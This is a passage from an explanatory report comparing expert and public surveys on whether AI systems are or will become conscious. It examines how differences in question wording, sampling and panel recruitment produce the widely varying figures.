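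For the third survey, *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience. The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, but only a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030. The median was 4.5% for 2025, 40% for 2040, 50% for 2050 and 65% for 2100.

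These are close to the AI researchers' forecasts, which reached 50% in 2050 and 70% in 2100, but the two surveys asked about different things. Caviola and Saad counted any computer system, including a simulation of a brain, which makes a digital mind easier to achieve. They also limited the question to systems with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's, which makes it harder. A system with faint visual experiences and no feelings would count in the 2024 survey but not in theirs. Nobody knows how far these differences cancel out, so the similar dates are only weak confirmation.

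The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad found them through research groups, professional contacts and published work on consciousness and AI welfare, and warn that this probably over-represented people who consider digital minds plausible or important. They refer readers to the 2024 survey for a larger and more representative sample of AI researchers.

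The answers fit that warning. Only 12% of their participants thought a digital mind would probably never be created, while a quarter of the AI researchers put the chance of "never" at 50% or higher. Their participants could simply know more about the subject, but people who doubt that machines can be conscious are also less likely to join a digital minds research group.

Dreksler and colleagues describe their results as broadly in line with all three surveys, because each group thinks conscious AI is unlikely at present but possible later. This is true, but the same description would fit a group with a median of only 10% for 2100. Testing whether AI researchers are unusually optimistic would require asking a broad sample of consciousness scientists the same questions about specific dates, and nobody appears to have done so.

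### Surveys of the public

In other surveys of the public, the share of Americans who see consciousness or sentience in current AI has ranged from 10% to two thirds, mostly because the surveys asked different questions.

The highest figure comes from Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming's 2024 study, in which two thirds of a stratified sample of 300 people in the US attributed at least some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Colombatto and Fleming asked participants whether ChatGPT could have the capacity for consciousness and other mental states, such as emotions and the ability to plan. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 100, according to ArnoldIT's *Survey Finds Two Thirds of us Believe Chatbots Are Conscious* (2024), a blog post that quotes the news site TechSpot.

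That doesn't mean two thirds said yes, since "some degree" can include a person who gave a rating of 10. The blog post's title is therefore misleading, and so is the headline of the University of Waterloo's press release, "Is AI conscious? Most people say yes".

The 2024 survey could have produced a similar headline. The median estimate of the chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed was 5% among the public and 1% among AI researchers, so at least half of each group gave it some chance. But it would be absurd to report this as "most AI researchers say AI is conscious".

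The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, gets much lower figures from its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 2021 and 2023. The institute asked US adults whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient, and whether ChatGPT is. They could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". According to *Public opinion on AI safety*, 20% said in 2023 that some AIs were already sentient, and 10% said that ChatGPT was.

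The AIMS team also asked people to guess "how many years from now" robots or AIs would be sentient. The median answer in 2023 was five years, or 2028. In May 2024, the public's median year for a 50% chance of subjective experience was 2050. These results are strange together because sentience, in the philosophers' sense, requires more than subjective experience, so it shouldn't arrive sooner. Asking for a single guess may lead people to name a much nearer date than asking when the chance reaches 50%.

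Dreksler and colleagues cite Ladak and Caviola's *Digital sentience skepticism* (2025), among other studies, for the finding that people doubt current AI has subjective experience but do not rule it out for the future. That study, like the 2024 survey, used participants from Prolific, so the two may share some biases.

One newer poll, YouGov (2025), asked 3,516 US adults on 30 April 2025 how likely it is that "some artificial intelligence (AI) systems will eventually develop consciousness". No more than 28% chose any one answer. This poll is much larger than the others, but "eventually" sets no date, so its results cannot confirm or contradict a forecast for 2034. They also don't measure how many people think today's systems are conscious.

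A September 2026 Politico poll may turn up in searches on this subject because Talking Points Memo covered it in a post titled *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*. The figures in the post are about extinction, with 63% of Americans seeing at least a "moderate risk" that AI will wipe out humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is apparently about the same poll. People can fear AI without thinking it feels anything, so these figures are not evidence about whether people attribute consciousness to AI.

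### Why the figures differ

The table shows how members of the public judged AI systems that existed when they answered.

| Survey | What people judged | Form of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming, published 2024 | Consciousness in ChatGPT | Rating from 1 to 100 | Two thirds saw some degree |
| AIMS, 2023 | Sentience in ChatGPT | Yes, no or not sure | 10% yes |
| AIMS, 2023 | Sentience in any existing robot or AI | Yes, no or not sure | 20% yes |
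| AIMS, late 2024 | Sentience in any existing robot or AI | Yes, no or not sure | 17% yes |
| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 | Subjective experience in any AI system | Probability | Median 5% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 | Subjective experience in any AI system | Earliest year when it is more likely than not | 18% chose 2024 |

These surveys could count the same person differently even if that person's view never changed. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious might rate it 5 out of 100, answer "no" when asked if it is sentient, answer "not sure" about AI in general because a laboratory might have something stranger, and give a probability of 5%. Colombatto and Fleming would count this person among the two thirds who see some consciousness in ChatGPT, but the AIMS team would not count them as a "yes" on either question.

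Asking whether any AI is sentient should also get at least as many "yes" answers as asking whether ChatGPT is, since anyone who thinks ChatGPT is sentient must think that some AI is. So if a newspaper reported 10% for the ChatGPT question one year and 20% for the broader question the next, the rise might come entirely from the change of question.

The philosophy paper *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes direct attributions, such as "ChatGPT is conscious", from indirect ones, such as "the chatbot cares", and points out that the same words can express different attitudes. All the surveys in the table ask for direct attributions. Someone who talks about a chatbot's feelings every day may still answer "no" when a researcher asks whether it is conscious.

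The most similar measures agree quite well. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 18% chose 2024, and the AIMS figures were 17% to 20%. Both are shares of people who think some existing AI has the capacity in question, though the surveys differ in their terms, answer options and recruitment methods.

### The limits of the public sample

How a survey recruits people matters because a matched online panel, such as Prolific's, is not a random sample. Matching the panel to the census on a few traits makes it representative only if its members think like other people with the same traits.

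The AIMS team tested this in November and December 2024 by giving its questions to two samples of US adults. It recruited 1,099 people through Ipsos and similar panels and 1,510 through Prolific's "representative sample" option, the kind of sample used in the 2024 survey. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports that the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. In the Ipsos sample, 17% said that sentient AI already exists, 45% said it does not and 38% were not sure. The Prolific figures were 11%, 64% and 25%.

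The Prolific participants were more educated, more liberal, less religious and more familiar with AI than the Ipsos sample. Among them, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. Correcting for such differences would leave most of the gap in moral concern for AI, because the traits the team examined explained only about 4% of it. Most of the gap must come from something else about people who use Prolific. The Ipsos sample is better matched but not random, because it also comes from panels that people choose to join.

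If the participants in May 2024 differed from the country in the same way, the public's figures for current AI may be too low, and so may the 43% share who wanted society to protect the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience. The effect on the long-range forecasts is harder to guess. In the Prolific sample, 41% thought sentient AI was possible, compared with 35% in the Ipsos sample, but 25% of each sample thought it was impossible.

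The platform cannot explain every disagreement between surveys. In the AIMS comparison, 57% of the Prolific sample and 66% of the Ipsos sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, but 31% of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey supported a government ban on AI with subjective experience. Part of the difference may arise because the AIMS team excludes people with no opinion before calculating its percentages. The wording of the two statements probably matters too.

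### Whether attribution has risen since May 2024

Dreksler and colleagues collected the survey responses between 8 and 30 May 2024, so the data are now two and a half years old. OpenAI released its first reasoning model later that year, in September. The survey's question about AI "today" therefore concerned systems that few people still use, and anyone citing the results should say when the data were collected.

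Growing use of AI doesn't necessarily mean that more people now think it is conscious. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it, but people who already see a mind in ChatGPT may choose to use it more. In the AIMS comparison, the Prolific sample had more experience with AI but was less likely to think that sentient AI exists. People also won't necessarily see more consciousness in AI as it becomes more intelligent. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) treats attributions of experience as distinct from attributions of intelligence.

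*AI and Consciousness: Shifting Focus Towards Tractable Questions*, a 2026 paper (distinct from Schwitzgebel's similarly titled book), states that recent studies reveal "a growing public readiness" to attribute consciousness to current technology. Its evidence includes a 2023 study of people's views on GPT-3, a voice chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner, followed by Colombatto and Fleming's study of ChatGPT. Both found that a majority attributed at least a little consciousness to the machines, but the two results cannot show growth because the studies asked different people about different machines.

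AIMS is better suited to measuring change because it repeats its questions. The share of respondents who said that sentient AI already exists was 18% in 2021, 20% in 2023 and 17% in the Ipsos sample in late 2024. Differences of this size could occur by chance in samples of about 1,100. So the only repeated survey with published results from after May 2024 shows no rise in this belief.

Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, reports that a broader measure, perceptions of mind in AI, did increase significantly between 2021 and 2023, as did moral concern for AI. People may have become more willing to attribute some mental capacities to AI but not more willing to say outright that it is sentient. The Sentience Institute ran another wave of AIMS in 2025, but the summary does not give its results.
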